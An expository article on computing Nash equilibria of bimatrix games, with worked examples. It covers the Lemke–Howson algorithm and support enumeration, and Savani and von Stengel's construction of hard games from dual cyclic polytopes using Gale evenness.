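# Bimatrix games that force exponential time on the Lemke–Howson algorithm and support enumeration

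## What is a bimatrix game, and how does geometry describe its equilibria?

In a bimatrix game, two players each pick one strategy from a finite list without seeing the other's pick. Two tables of numbers, one per player, give the payoffs. John Nash proved in 1951 that every such game has an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies, possibly randomized, from which neither player gains by deviating alone. In 1964 Lemke and Howson published an algorithm that computes one, and it became the classical method.

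The Lemke–Howson algorithm usually ran fast, but for forty years nobody knew whether it always did. Nobody had a method with a good guarantee on its running time, except for zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss and linear programming finds the answer. Savani and von Stengel (2006), in *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games*, recall that the complexity theorist Christos Papadimitriou had ranked the search for such a method among the two "most important concrete open questions" of theoretical computer science. Lemke–Howson was an obvious candidate until Savani and von Stengel (2004), in *Exponentially many steps for finding a Nash equilibrium in a bimatrix game*, built games on which it takes exponentially many steps.

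Part of the difficulty was that the algorithm leaves its user one free choice, at the first step. As McLennan and Tourky point out in *Imitation Games and Computation*, a bad worst case therefore needs games that are slow from every starting choice. Earlier examples did not meet this requirement, although von Stengel (2002) wrote in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* that the algorithm takes exponential time on some specially constructed games, even zero-sum ones. Savani explains in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games* that the zero-sum examples suggested by the work of Murty and Goldfarb produce one long path of a related algorithm, not of Lemke–Howson itself. Even if someone could adapt them, a single edge joins the two ends of that path, so a different first choice would finish almost at once.

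*An Experimental Analysis of Lemke-Howson Algorithm* (Codenotti, De Rossi and Pagan, 2008) later measured how long the algorithm usually takes on games with uniformly random payoffs. With 20 strategies per player, over about 7.5 million runs, the most common run length was two steps, and three quarters of the runs finished within 34. The average number of steps grew roughly like the seventh power of the number of strategies, which is steep but still far from exponential. However, an average over random games does not limit how many steps the algorithm can take on the worst game.

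### Strategies and best responses

A bimatrix game has two payoff matrices, A for player 1 and B for player 2. Player 1 has m strategies, the rows of both matrices, and player 2 has n strategies, the columns. If player 1 picks row i and player 2 picks column j, player 1 receives the entry of A in row i and column j, and player 2 receives the corresponding entry of B. The rows are numbered 1 to m and the columns m+1 to m+n, so that each strategy has its own number.

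*Unit Vector Games* (Savani and von Stengel, 2016) contains the following 3×3 game, which is small enough to work through by hand. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 4 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 0 |

A is the 3 × 3 identity matrix, and B has rows (0, 2, 4), (3, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 0). We number the rows 1 to 3 and the columns 4 to 6. Player 1's best responses to columns 4, 5 and 6 are rows 1, 2 and 3, respectively. Player 2's best response to row 1 is column 6, and from there the best responses lead to row 3, column 5, row 2, column 4 and back to row 1. At any pair of single strategies, at least one player gains by switching, so no such pair is an equilibrium.

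The players can also randomize. A mixed strategy x for player 1 is a list of m probabilities, one for each row, that sum to 1. A mixed strategy y for player 2 is a similar list of n probabilities for the columns. A pure strategy is a mixed strategy that puts probability 1 on one row or column. The support of a mixed strategy consists of the rows or columns that it plays with a probability above zero. An equilibrium is completely mixed if both players use all their pure strategies with positive probability.

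Row i earns player 1 an expected payoff of (Ay)ᵢ, the i-th entry of Ay, against y, and the mixed strategy x earns the weighted average xᵀAy. A best response to y is an x that maximizes this average. Similarly, column j earns player 2 an expected payoff of (Bᵀx)ⱼ against x, where Bᵀ is B with rows and columns swapped, and a best response to x is a y that maximizes xᵀBy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair (x, y) in which each strategy is a best response to the other.

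There are infinitely many mixed strategies, so this definition looks hard to check. Nash's best-response condition makes it finite: *x is a best response to y exactly when every pure strategy in the support of x is itself a best response to y.* To see why, let u be the largest entry of Ay, the most that any single row earns. Then

xᵀAy = u − Σᵢ xᵢ (u − (Ay)ᵢ).

No term in the sum is negative, so the payoff of x is at most u. It equals u only if every term is zero, meaning that (Ay)ᵢ = u for each row i with xᵢ > 0.

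In the 3×3 game, let x = (1/3, 2/3, 0) and y = (1/2, 1/2, 0). Against y, the three rows give player 1 expected payoffs of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and x uses only the first two rows. Against x, columns 4, 5 and 6 give player 2 expected payoffs of 3 · 2/3 = 2, 2 and 4 · 1/3 = 4/3, and y uses only columns 4 and 5. Both players use only best responses, so the pair is an equilibrium. Player 1's probabilities make player 2 indifferent between columns 4 and 5, and player 2's probabilities make player 1 indifferent between rows 1 and 2.

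### Labels

In 1974 Lloyd Shapley introduced a way to check the condition by counting labels. Each mixed strategy has a set of labels, taken from the numbers 1 to m+n that identify the two players' pure strategies. Its labels are the numbers of its owner's pure strategies that it plays with probability zero and of the opponent's pure strategies that are best responses to it.

A pair (x, y) is completely labeled if every number from 1 to m+n is a label of x or of y. The equilibria are exactly the completely labeled pairs, because a missing label would be a pure strategy that its owner plays even though it is not a best response, which Nash's condition forbids.

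For the equilibrium above:

- Labels 1 and 2 belong to y, since rows 1 and 2 both earn the maximum of 1/2 against it.
- Label 3 belongs to x, which never plays row 3.
- Labels 4 and 5 belong to x, since columns 4 and 5 both earn the maximum of 2 against it.
- Label 6 belongs to y, which never plays column 6.

So x has the labels 3, 4, 5 and y has 1, 2, 6, with nothing missing and nothing twice.

Labels can also be drawn on the triangle of player 1's mixed strategies, whose corners are the three rows. Player 2's expected payoff is always 2 from column 5, 3x₂ from column 4 and 4x₁ from column 6. Column 4 is a best response where x₂ ≥ 2/3, column 6 where x₁ ≥ 1/2, and column 5 in the rest of the triangle, with ties along the two dividing lines. The equilibrium strategy (1/3, 2/3, 0) is where the line x₂ = 2/3 meets the side of the triangle on which row 3 has probability zero.

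### Nondegenerate games

The example has no repeated labels and is nondegenerate, a property the algorithms rely on. A game is nondegenerate if no mixed strategy has more pure best responses than pure strategies in its support. If x has s pure strategies in its support, it has m − s labels for unplayed rows and one more for each pure best response. In a nondegenerate game, x therefore has at most m labels, and y likewise has at most n. An equilibrium needs all m+n labels, so x must have exactly m, y must have exactly n, and no label can occur twice. Both players therefore use equally many pure strategies in equilibrium.

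A small change breaks this. If the 3 in matrix B is raised to 4, column 4 becomes a best response already where x₂ ≥ 1/2. The two dividing lines in the triangle now meet at (1/2, 1/2, 0). All three columns earn 2 against that strategy, so it has three best responses but a support of only size two. Savani and von Stengel use this altered game to show that player 2's equilibrium strategy is no longer unique, since it can be any mixture of (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

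Such coincidences are rare when payoffs are unrelated. In a degenerate game the payoffs must satisfy some equation, and von Stengel notes that payoffs drawn independently from a continuous distribution do so with probability zero. He cautions that games derived from a tree of successive moves are often degenerate, because the same payoff then appears in several cells. The hard games of Savani and von Stengel are all nondegenerate, so ties do not cause their difficulty.

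### The two polytopes

A polytope is a bounded region defined by finitely many linear inequalities, such as a polygon in the plane or a cube in three dimensions. Its vertices are its corners, and its facets are its flat sides of highest dimension. On each facet, one of the inequalities holds with equality. After one change of scale, the labels correspond to facets of polytopes.

Fix a mixed strategy x, and let v be the most that any column earns against it. Then every entry of Bᵀx is at most v, with equality exactly at the best responses. The awkward part is that v varies with x. Dividing x by v gets rid of it: the rescaled vector satisfies Bᵀx ≤ **1**, where **1** is the vector of all ones, and the best responses are the columns at which equality holds. The same step for player 2 gives a second region, and together these are the best-response polytopes of the game:

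P = {x : x ≥ 0, Bᵀx ≤ **1**},  Q = {y : Ay ≤ **1**, y ≥ 0}.

The entries of a point of P need not sum to 1, but dividing a nonzero point by the sum of its entries turns it back into a mixed strategy. If the point has a best-response label, the payoff v is 1 divided by that sum, so the rescaling loses no information.

Dividing by v requires v to be positive, and the regions must also be bounded. Both conditions hold if the payoffs are nonnegative and neither A nor Bᵀ has a column of zeros. Adding a large enough constant to all of each player's payoffs always ensures this. It raises the payoff of each of a player's strategies by the same amount, so the best responses and equilibria don't change.

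P lies in m-dimensional space and Q in n-dimensional space. Each is defined by m+n inequalities, one for each pure strategy in the game. A point of P has label i if xᵢ = 0 and label m+j if (Bᵀx)ⱼ = 1. A point of Q has label i if (Ay)ᵢ = 1 and label m+j if yⱼ = 0. In a nondegenerate game, no point of P lies on more than m facets, and any point on m facets is a vertex. Equilibria are therefore pairs of vertices, one from each polytope, that together have all m+n labels.

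The only completely labeled pair that does not give an equilibrium is (0, 0), because a zero vector cannot be scaled to sum to 1. The pair is completely labeled because the origin of P has labels 1 to m, since no row has positive weight, and the origin of Q has labels m+1 to m+n. It is called the artificial equilibrium, and the Lemke–Howson algorithm starts there. No other completely labeled pair contains a zero vector. If x = 0, then x has no best-response labels, so y must have all the labels m+1 to m+n and is therefore zero too.

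For the 3×3 game, P consists of the nonnegative points with 3x₂ ≤ 1, 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ ≤ 1 and 4x₁ ≤ 1. Since A is the identity matrix, Q is the unit cube, with each yⱼ between 0 and 1. Label 1 marks the side of the cube where y₁ = 1, and label 4 marks the opposite side, where y₁ = 0. Labels 2 and 5 mark the corresponding sides for y₂, and labels 3 and 6 those for y₃. Each vertex of the cube lies on exactly one side from each opposite pair, so it is easy to find the partner, if there is one, for each of the eight vertices of P.

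| Vertex of P | Its labels | As a mixed strategy | Labels still needed | Matching vertex of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 1, 2, 3 | none | 4, 5, 6 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1/4, 0, 0) | 2, 3, 6 | (1, 0, 0) | 1, 4, 5 | none |
| (1/4, 0, 1/4) | 2, 5, 6 | (1/2, 0, 1/2) | 1, 3, 4 | none |
| (1/4, 1/4, 0) | 3, 5, 6 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1, 2, 4 | none |
| (1/6, 1/3, 0) | 3, 4, 5 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 1, 2, 6 | (1, 1, 0) |
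| (0, 1/3, 0) | 1, 3, 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 2, 5, 6 | none |
| (0, 1/3, 1/6) | 1, 4, 5 | (0, 2/3, 1/3) | 2, 3, 6 | none |
| (0, 0, 1/2) | 1, 2, 5 | (0, 0, 1) | 3, 4, 6 | none |

Six of the rows fail because they would need a vertex on two opposite sides of the cube. The first row is the artificial equilibrium. The remaining pair, (1/6, 1/3, 0) with (1, 1, 0), rescales to the game's only equilibrium, x = (1/3, 2/3, 0) and y = (1/2, 1/2, 0).

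### What exponential time means

Listing the vertices and comparing their labels, as in the table, is an algorithm for finding an equilibrium. It works for every nondegenerate game, but it is impractical for large ones because their polytopes have too many vertices. If A is the n×n identity matrix, Q is an n-dimensional cube with 2ⁿ vertices, which is 8 for n = 3 and more than a thousand trillion for n = 50. Other games have polytopes with even more vertices.

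An algorithm's running time depends on the size n of its input, which here is the number of bits needed to write down the two payoff matrices. The algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most a constant times some fixed power of n steps, such as n³. It runs in exponential time if the number of steps grows like cⁿ for some constant c above 1, such as 2ⁿ. In the hard games, the number of bits is polynomial in the number of strategies, so it is enough to count steps against the number of strategies.

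Savani and von Stengel compare an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps with one that takes n³. At one minute per step, both take about 1,000 steps, or 17 hours, when n = 10. On a machine 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) times faster, the n³ algorithm can handle n = 400 in the same 17 hours, while the 2ⁿ algorithm can handle n = 26.

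## How do the Lemke–Howson algorithm and support enumeration find an equilibrium?

For the 3×3 game, the equilibrium came from a table of all eight vertices of P. The Lemke–Howson algorithm usually visits only some of the vertices. It starts at the artificial equilibrium (0, 0), drops one label, and moves from vertex to vertex until it picks that label up again. Support enumeration guesses which strategies the two players use and doesn't need the polytopes.

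### The Lemke–Howson algorithm

In a nondegenerate m×n game, every vertex of P lies on exactly m facets and so has m labels. A point that leaves one of these facets but stays on the other m − 1 can only move along a single edge, and at the far end it meets exactly one new facet. Each move therefore drops one label and picks up another. Moves in Q work the same way, with n labels.

1. Start at the pair (0, 0) and choose any label k from 1 to m+n as the missing label.
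2. Drop k. This is a move in P if k is a row, and a move in Q if k is a column.
3. Look at the label that the last move picked up. If it is k, stop: the pair is completely labeled, and rescaling turns it into an equilibrium.
4. If it is any other label, the current vertex of the other polytope already has it, so the pair now has it twice. Drop this duplicate from the other vertex, by a move in the other polytope, and go back to step 3.

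The moves alternate between P and Q, and each move changes the vertex in one polytope while the vertex in the other stays fixed. Savani and von Stengel trace the path for missing label 1 in the 3×3 game. The path starts at x = (0, 0, 0), which has labels 1, 2, 3, and y = (0, 0, 0), which has labels 4, 5, 6.

| Move | Polytope | Drops | New vertex | Its labels | Picks up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
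| 1 | P | 1 | (1/4, 0, 0) | 2, 3, 6 | 6 |
| 2 | Q | 6 | (0, 0, 1) | 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| 3 | P | 3 | (1/4, 0, 1/4) | 2, 5, 6 | 5 |
| 4 | Q | 5 | (0, 1, 1) | 2, 3, 4 | 2 |
| 5 | P | 2 | (1/4, 1/4, 0) | 3, 5, 6 | 3 |
| 6 | Q | 3 | (0, 1, 0) | 2, 4, 6 | 6 |
| 7 | P | 6 | (1/6, 1/3, 0) | 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| 8 | Q | 4 | (1, 1, 0) | 1, 2, 6 | 1 |

Move 8 picks up the missing label, so the algorithm stops, at the vertex pair of the game's only equilibrium.

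In terms of strategies, player 1 begins with row 1 and player 2 replies with column 6, the best response to row 1. Row 3 is the best response to column 6, so it joins player 1's support in move 3. Then column 5 joins player 2's support. In move 5, row 2 replaces row 3 in player 1's support, and in move 6, column 6 leaves player 2's support. The path had to pass through row 3 and column 6, although neither is part of the equilibrium.

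Each move takes polynomial time to compute, so whether the algorithm is fast depends on the number of moves. In move 1, x₁ grows from zero while x₂ and x₃ stay at zero. The inequality 4x₁ ≤ 1 becomes tight at x₁ = 1/4, before 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ ≤ 1 does at x₁ = 1/2, so the edge ends at x₁ = 1/4 and the new label is 6. In general, as von Stengel explains, a move is a pivot, in which one variable of a linear system enters the solution and a comparison of ratios determines which variable leaves.

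Von Stengel also gives the path an economic interpretation, which goes back to Wilson and van den Elzen. Suppose player 1 receives a subsidy for playing row 1, just large enough to make row 1 a best response. With that subsidy, the pairs after moves 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all equilibria. The subsidy is 1 after move 2, 1/2 after move 4, 1 again after move 6, and 0 after move 8, so the algorithm stops there. The subsidy does not fall steadily, and its size after move 4 does not indicate how many moves remain.

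### Why the path ends, and why the number of equilibria is odd

For a fixed missing label k, every pair of vertices with all labels except possibly k has m+n labels, counting repeats. The pair is therefore either completely labeled, or it lacks k and has exactly one duplicate label.

If the pair has a duplicate label, exactly two moves keep all the labels other than k. One drops the duplicate in P, and the other drops it in Q. If the pair is completely labeled, the only such move drops k. If we draw each pair as a dot and each of these moves as a line between two dots, every dot has one or two lines.

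The algorithm always leaves a dot by the line on which it did not arrive. It never returns to a dot, because it would have to reach the first repeated dot on an unused line, and the path has already used every line there. Since P and Q have finitely many vertices, the path must end, and it can only end at a dot with a single line. That dot is completely labeled and is not (0, 0), so it is an equilibrium.

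In the same picture, the dots and lines form separate paths and closed loops. The ends of the paths are exactly the completely labeled pairs, and each path has two ends, so the number of completely labeled pairs is even. All of them except (0, 0) are equilibria, so *a nondegenerate bimatrix game has an odd number of equilibria*, and in particular at least one. This proof of existence does not rely on Nash's theorem.

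One of von Stengel's examples is a 3×2 game with three equilibria. With missing label 2, one path leads from (0, 0) to one of the equilibria and a second path joins the other two. The algorithm follows only the first path. Changing the missing label and restarting from an equilibrium already found can lead to new equilibria, but not always to all of them. Shapley reported a counterexample, which he credited to Wilson.

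The paths also have a direction. In *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, von Stengel (2021) uses determinants to give each end of a path a sign, called its index, and shows that the two ends of a path have opposite signs. All equilibria that the algorithm can reach from (0, 0) therefore have the same index.

Savani and von Stengel prove the stronger result that the path never returns to a vertex x of P that it has left, even with a different partner in Q. If it did, x would appear with three different vertices of Q, all having the n − 1 labels, other than k, that x lacks. But the points of Q with those n − 1 labels lie on a line, which contains at most two vertices of Q. The same holds with P and Q exchanged. So if one of the polytopes has V vertices, the path makes at most V − 1 moves in it. Every second move is in that polytope, so the path has fewer than 2V moves in total. This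 limit is exponential, so it allows very long paths.

In degenerate games, a move can meet several new facets at once. The lexicographic method breaks these ties as if the inequalities had been changed by infinitesimal amounts.

### Only m+n paths

Since the missing label is the only free choice, an m×n game offers m+n paths from (0, 0), some of which may end at the same equilibrium. In the 3×3 game all six do, but their lengths differ:

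| Missing label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of moves | 8 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 7 |

Starting with label 2 or 5 takes half as many moves as starting with label 1 or 4. A program doesn't need to know the best label in advance, because it can follow all the paths at once, making one move on each in turn, and stop as soon as any of them ends. This takes at most m+n times as many moves as the shortest path, so one short path is enough to make a game easy.

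### Comparison with the simplex method

Lemke and Howson followed the idea of the simplex method, which George Dantzig developed in 1947 (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023, *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games*). The simplex method solves linear programs by walking along the edges of a polytope, down towards its lowest point or up towards its highest. Often several edges lead down, and a pivot rule decides between them.

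In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built linear programs on which a standard pivot rule needs exponentially many steps. Gärtner and Ziegler (1994), in *Randomized simplex algorithms on Klee-Minty cubes*, describe them as follows. For some ε between 0 and 1/2, minimize xₙ subject to

0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1,  εxᵢ₋₁ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − εxᵢ₋₁ for i = 2, …, n.

The polytope is a slightly deformed cube with 2ⁿ vertices. For n = 3 and ε = 1/3, the heights x₃ of its eight vertices are 1, 8/9, 7/9, 2/3, 1/3, 2/9, 1/9 and 0, and an edge joins each vertex to the next on the list. A walk from top to bottom can therefore visit all eight, but another edge joins the top vertex (0, 0, 1) directly to the bottom vertex (0, 0, 0).

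The pivot rule decides which of these walks the method takes. According to *Klee-Minty Example*, an online tool for trying out pivots, the simplex method needs 2ⁿ − 1 pivots if it always chooses the variable with the largest coefficient, but only one if it chooses the smallest. Gärtner and Ziegler show that a walk that picks at random among the descending edges takes at most n(n+1)/2 steps on average from any starting vertex, which is 1,275 steps for n = 50.

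A Klee–Minty example is slow for particular pivot rules, but a different rule can solve it quickly. Researchers have built similar examples for many other rules, though each new rule needs a new argument. Savani and von Stengel stress that Lemke–Howson has no pivot rule to change. If all m+n paths in a game are long, every version of the algorithm that starts at (0, 0) must follow a long path.

### Support enumeration

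By Nash's best-response condition, all the strategies in a support earn equal payoffs, so once the two supports are known, the probabilities follow from linear equations. Support enumeration tries out possible supports, and in a nondegenerate game it only needs to try pairs of equal size:

1. Choose a set of rows and a set of columns of the same size.
2. Find probabilities for the chosen columns that sum to 1 and give all the chosen rows equal payoffs. Find probabilities for the chosen rows that do the same for the chosen columns.
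3. Reject the pair if the equations have no solution or if some probability is not positive.
4. Reject the pair if some row or column outside the chosen sets earns more than those inside.
5. Stop if the pair has passed both checks, and otherwise try the next one.

A natural first guess for the 3×3 game is that both players use all three of their strategies. Player 1's payoff matrix is the identity, so the three rows earn equal payoffs only if y = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). For player 2, the three columns earn 3x₂, 2 and 4x₁, which are equal only if x₂ = 2/3 and x₁ = 1/2. Then x₃ would have to be −1/6, so step 3 rejects this pair of supports.

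Support enumeration then tries rows 1 and 2 with columns 4 and 5. The two rows earn the same payoff when y = (1/2, 1/2, 0). Columns 4 and 5 earn 3x₂ and 2, which are equal when x₂ = 2/3 and x₁ = 1/3. All four probabilities are positive, so the pair passes step 3. Row 3 and column 6 earn less than the chosen strategies, so the pair also passes step 4 and gives the equilibrium.

A pair can also pass step 3 and fail step 4. The simplest example is row 1 with column 4. Each player uses one strategy with probability 1, so there are no probabilities to solve for, but player 2 earns 0 from column 4 and could earn 4 from column 6.

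### Counting supports and vertices

The number of equal-sized support pairs to try is the binomial coefficient "m+n choose n", minus 1. Von Stengel counts them by matching each pair with a set of n of the m+n labels. Player 1 uses the rows in the set, and player 2 uses the columns not in it. These two supports always have the same size, and every pair of equal-sized supports arises from exactly one set. The count excludes the set of all n columns, because it makes both supports empty.

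An n×n game has roughly 4ⁿ/√(πn) pairs of supports of equal size. Checking only these pairs saves little, because there are only about 4ⁿ pairs in total. By contrast, an n-dimensional polytope with 2n facets has at most about 0.9 · 2.6ⁿ/√n vertices when n is even, and slightly fewer when n is odd.

| Size of game | Pairs of equal-sized supports | Largest possible number of vertices of P |
|---|---|---|
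| 3×3 | 19 | 8 |
| 10×10 | 184,755 | 4,004 |
| 20×20 | about 138 billion | about 40 million |

Most pairs of supports don't correspond to any pair of vertices, because the solution of their equations has a negative probability or gives a strategy outside the supports a higher payoff. In a nondegenerate game, each vertex of P belongs to at most one equilibrium, so listing vertices is a better way to find all the equilibria than listing supports, although the numbers of vertices and support pairs both grow exponentially.

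### What counts as hard

Both methods can stop early, so the size of the search space does not determine how long it takes to find one equilibrium. A family of games is hard for Lemke–Howson if the length of even the shortest of the m+n paths grows exponentially with the number of strategies.

Support enumeration has no such natural measure, because the supports can be tested in any order, and a lucky first guess finds an equilibrium immediately. Savani and von Stengel discuss a family of n×n games that shows how much the order matters. Against each pure strategy, the opponent has one reply that earns 1, and all the others earn 0. Following these replies from row 1 leads through all 2n pure strategies before returning to row 1. In the only equilibrium, both players play all their strategies with equal probability. A search that begins with small supports tests every other pair of supports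 first, which takes exponential time, whereas a search that begins with the full supports needs one test. Lemke–Howson follows the replies and finishes in 2n moves.

Savani and von Stengel therefore use the expected number of tests when the order is random. Suppose that there are U pairs of supports to test and E of them give an equilibrium. Any particular failing pair comes before all E successful ones with probability 1/(E+1), because each of these E+1 pairs is equally likely to come first. There are U − E failing pairs, so the search runs through (U − E)/(E + 1) of them on average before it succeeds, and the expected number of tests is

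(U − E)/(E + 1) + 1.

For the 3×3 game, U = 19 and E = 1, which gives an average of 10 tests. For the 10×10 game in the family above, the average is 92,378. But that game isn't hard, since anyone would think to try the full supports early. An exponential average is convincing evidence of hardness only if no such obvious guess finds an equilibrium.

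## How can a game be built from dual cyclic polytopes?

In the examples so far, we started with the payoff matrices and derived the polytopes from them. To build a game with long paths or many equilibria, it is easier to start with two polytopes whose vertices we know, label their facets, and then calculate the payoff matrices. This works because the equilibria and the Lemke–Howson paths depend only on the labels and the combinatorial types of the polytopes, not on the exact coordinates.

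An m×n game needs an m-dimensional polytope for P and an n-dimensional one for Q. Each must have m+n facets, labeled 1 to m+n, and no vertex may lie on more facets than the dimension requires. At least one pair of vertices must be completely labeled, to serve as the artificial equilibrium. All other completely labeled pairs then become equilibria of the game.

The choice of labels makes a large difference even for the simplest polytopes. Savani takes two three-dimensional cubes, P and Q, and varies only the labels of Q. In P, opposite facets have labels 1 and 4, 2 and 5, and 3 and 6.

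| Labels of opposite facets in Q | Completely labeled pairs | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4, 2 and 5, 3 and 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 1 and 4, 3 and 5, 2 and 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 and 4, 1 and 5, 2 and 6 | 2 | 1 |

A vertex of a cube has exactly one label from each opposite pair. Suppose Q has the labels in the bottom row and x has label 1. Then x lacks 4, so y must have 4 and therefore lacks 3, so x must have 3. By the same reasoning, x must also have 2. Otherwise, x has 4, 5 and 6. With the labels in the top row, x having label 1 implies nothing about its other labels, so all eight vertices of P have partners.

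### The moment curve and the dual cyclic polytope

The moment curve in dimension d consists of the points μ(t) = (t, t², …, tᵈ) for all real numbers t. For d = 2 it is a parabola. Given N numbers t₁ < t₂ < … < t_N, the cyclic polytope is the smallest convex set that contains the points μ(t₁), …, μ(t_N), and these points are its vertices.

A game needs a polytope with a known number of facets, not vertices, so the construction uses the dual, in which facets and vertices trade places. Let cᵢ be μ(tᵢ) minus the average of all N points. The dual cyclic polytope is

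{z : cᵢᵀz ≤ 1 for i = 1, …, N}.

Each vertex of the cyclic polytope corresponds to a facet of the dual, and each facet corresponds to a vertex of the dual. For an m×n game, P and Q each have N = m+n facets, with dimension d = m for P and d = n for Q.

### Gale evenness

Each vertex of the dual has a bitstring of length N, in which bit i is 1 if the vertex lies on facet i and 0 if it doesn't, so the string has exactly d ones. In 1963 David Gale showed that a string with d ones encodes a vertex exactly when every run of 1s between two 0s has even length. A string may therefore contain 0110 or 011110, but not 010 or 01110.

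A hyperplane is the set of solutions of one linear equation, a₁x₁ + … + a_dx_d = a₀. On the moment curve this becomes the polynomial equation a₁t + … + a_dtᵈ = a₀, which has at most d solutions, counted with multiplicity. A hyperplane through d of the N points therefore meets the curve nowhere else. The curve crosses the hyperplane at each of these d points, because touching it without crossing would count as a double solution and bring the total above d.

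The d chosen points span a facet of the cyclic polytope exactly when the other N − d points all lie on the same side of the hyperplane through them. The curve changes sides at each chosen point, so two of the other points are on the same side only if the number of chosen points between them is even.

For d = 2 and four facets, six four-bit strings have two 1s. The strings 1010 and 0101 fail because each has a single 1 between two 0s. The other four, 1100, 0110, 0011 and 1001, encode the corners of a quadrilateral.

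The string 1001 passes because neither of its 1s lies between two 0s. When d is even, joining the ends of a valid string forms a circle on which every run of 1s has even length, so shifting the string around the circle gives another valid string. This fails for odd d. With d = 3, for example, the string 10110 is valid but its shift 01011 is not.

### Edges as jumps

A move along an edge leaves one facet and meets another, so one 1 in the string becomes 0 and one 0 becomes 1. Gale evenness determines which 0 changes. Savani and von Stengel give an example with d = 4 and eight facets. Dropping facet 1 from 11110000 leaves a run of three 1s, which needs one more 1 beside it. Putting it in position 1 would restore the old vertex, so it must go in position 5, giving the vertex 01111000.

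In general, a move changes a block 1ᵖ0 into 01ᵖ, or 01ᵖ into 1ᵖ0, where 1ᵖ means p ones in a row and p is even. The direction depends on where the dropped 1 is in its run. Since the run has even length, exactly one side of the dropped 1 has an odd number of the run's other 1s, and the dropped 1 jumps over those. For even d, the jump can wrap around from the end of the string to the start. If we drop the last 1 of 1001, it jumps over the 1 in position 1 and lands in position 2, which gives 1100.

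A Lemke–Howson path on two dual cyclic polytopes is therefore a series of jumps in two bitstrings, so anyone who knows the labels can trace it by hand without calculating payoffs.

### From the polytopes to the payoff matrices

To get actual matrices, we have to move the two polytopes so that they have the form of best-response polytopes. Choose a completely labeled pair of vertices (x′, y′) to become the artificial equilibrium, and renumber the labels so that x′ has labels 1 to m. Write the polytope that will become P as

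Cz ≤ p,  Dz ≤ q,

where Cz ≤ p contains the m inequalities that are tight at x′, and Dz ≤ q contains the other n.

1. The m tight inequalities determine the vertex x′, so the matrix C is invertible. Let x = p − Cz. This change of coordinates moves x′ to the origin and turns Cz ≤ p into x ≥ 0.
2. Substitute z = C⁻¹(p − x) into the other inequalities. They become −DC⁻¹x ≤ r, with r = q − DC⁻¹p.
3. Every entry of r is positive, because x′ lies on none of the other n facets. Divide each inequality by its entry of r. The result is Bᵀx ≤ **1**, which gives B.
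4. Do the same for the other polytope, starting from y′, to get A.

The quadrilateral is small enough to carry this out. With t = 1, 2, 3, 4, the vectors cᵢ are (−1.5, −6.5), (−0.5, −3.5), (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 8.5). Taking the vertex 1100 as x′, we get

x₁ ≥ 0,  x₂ ≥ 0,  x₁/2 − x₂/2 ≤ 1,  x₁/6 + x₂/2 ≤ 1.

The vertices are now (0, 0), (2, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 2), with bitstrings 1100, 0110, 0011 and 1001. If we use the same quadrilateral with the same labels for Q, and 0011 as y′, then A turns out to be equal to B. Multiplying all payoffs by 6 gives this game:

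| | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Row 2** | −3, −3 | 3, 3 |

The game has two equilibria in pure strategies, row 1 with column 3 and row 2 with column 4. In a third equilibrium, the players use x = (3/4, 1/4) and y = (1/4, 3/4). So every vertex of P except the origin belongs to an equilibrium. Adding 4 to each payoff would make all payoffs positive without changing the combinatorial type of either polytope.

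The numbers grow quickly in larger games, but the input size stays polynomial. If the tᵢ are the whole numbers from 1 to N, the largest coordinate on the moment curve is Nᵈ, which takes about d·log₂N bits to write down. However, the entries must be very accurate.

Some labelings do not give a game. Savani describes pairs of dual cyclic polytopes whose labels leave no pair of vertices completely labeled, so there is no such pair to move to the origin.

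### Counting the vertices

Gale evenness also makes it easy to count the vertices. We need the number of valid strings with d ones and n zeros. If d = 2ℓ is even, the string either consists of ℓ pairs 11 and n zeros in any order, or it has a single 1 at each end, with ℓ − 1 pairs and n zeros in between. This gives

(ℓ+n choose ℓ) + (ℓ+n−1 choose ℓ−1)

vertices, which is 3 + 1 = 4 for the quadrilateral. If d = 2ℓ + 1 is odd, there is one leftover 1 at the left or right end, and the number is 2 · (ℓ+n choose ℓ).

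Peter McMullen proved in 1970 that no polytope with the same dimension and number of facets has more vertices than a dual cyclic polytope. For square games, where n = d = 2ℓ, the larger term in the formula for the number of vertices is (3ℓ choose ℓ), which grows roughly like (27/4)^ℓ, or about 2.6ᵈ.

### The largest number of equilibria

Game theorists first used these polytopes to build games with many equilibria. If each player's payoff matrix is the n×n identity matrix, the game has 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, one for each nonempty set of strategies, with both players mixing equally over that set. In the 1990s Thomas Quint and Martin Shubik conjectured that no nondegenerate n×n game has more.

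For n up to 3, this holds because P has at most 2ⁿ vertices and the origin doesn't count. For n = 4, P can have 20 vertices, but Keiding (1997) and McLennan and Park (1999) proved that at most 15 of them belong to equilibria.

The conjecture fails for n = 6, where it allows at most 63 equilibria. Von Stengel (1999), in *New maximal numbers of equilibria in bimatrix games*, constructed a 6×6 game with 75 equilibria. Both of its polytopes are dual cyclic. The facets of P are labeled 1, 2, 3, 4, …, 11, 12 and those of Q are labeled 2, 1, 4, 3, …, 12, 11, in the order of the bitstrings.

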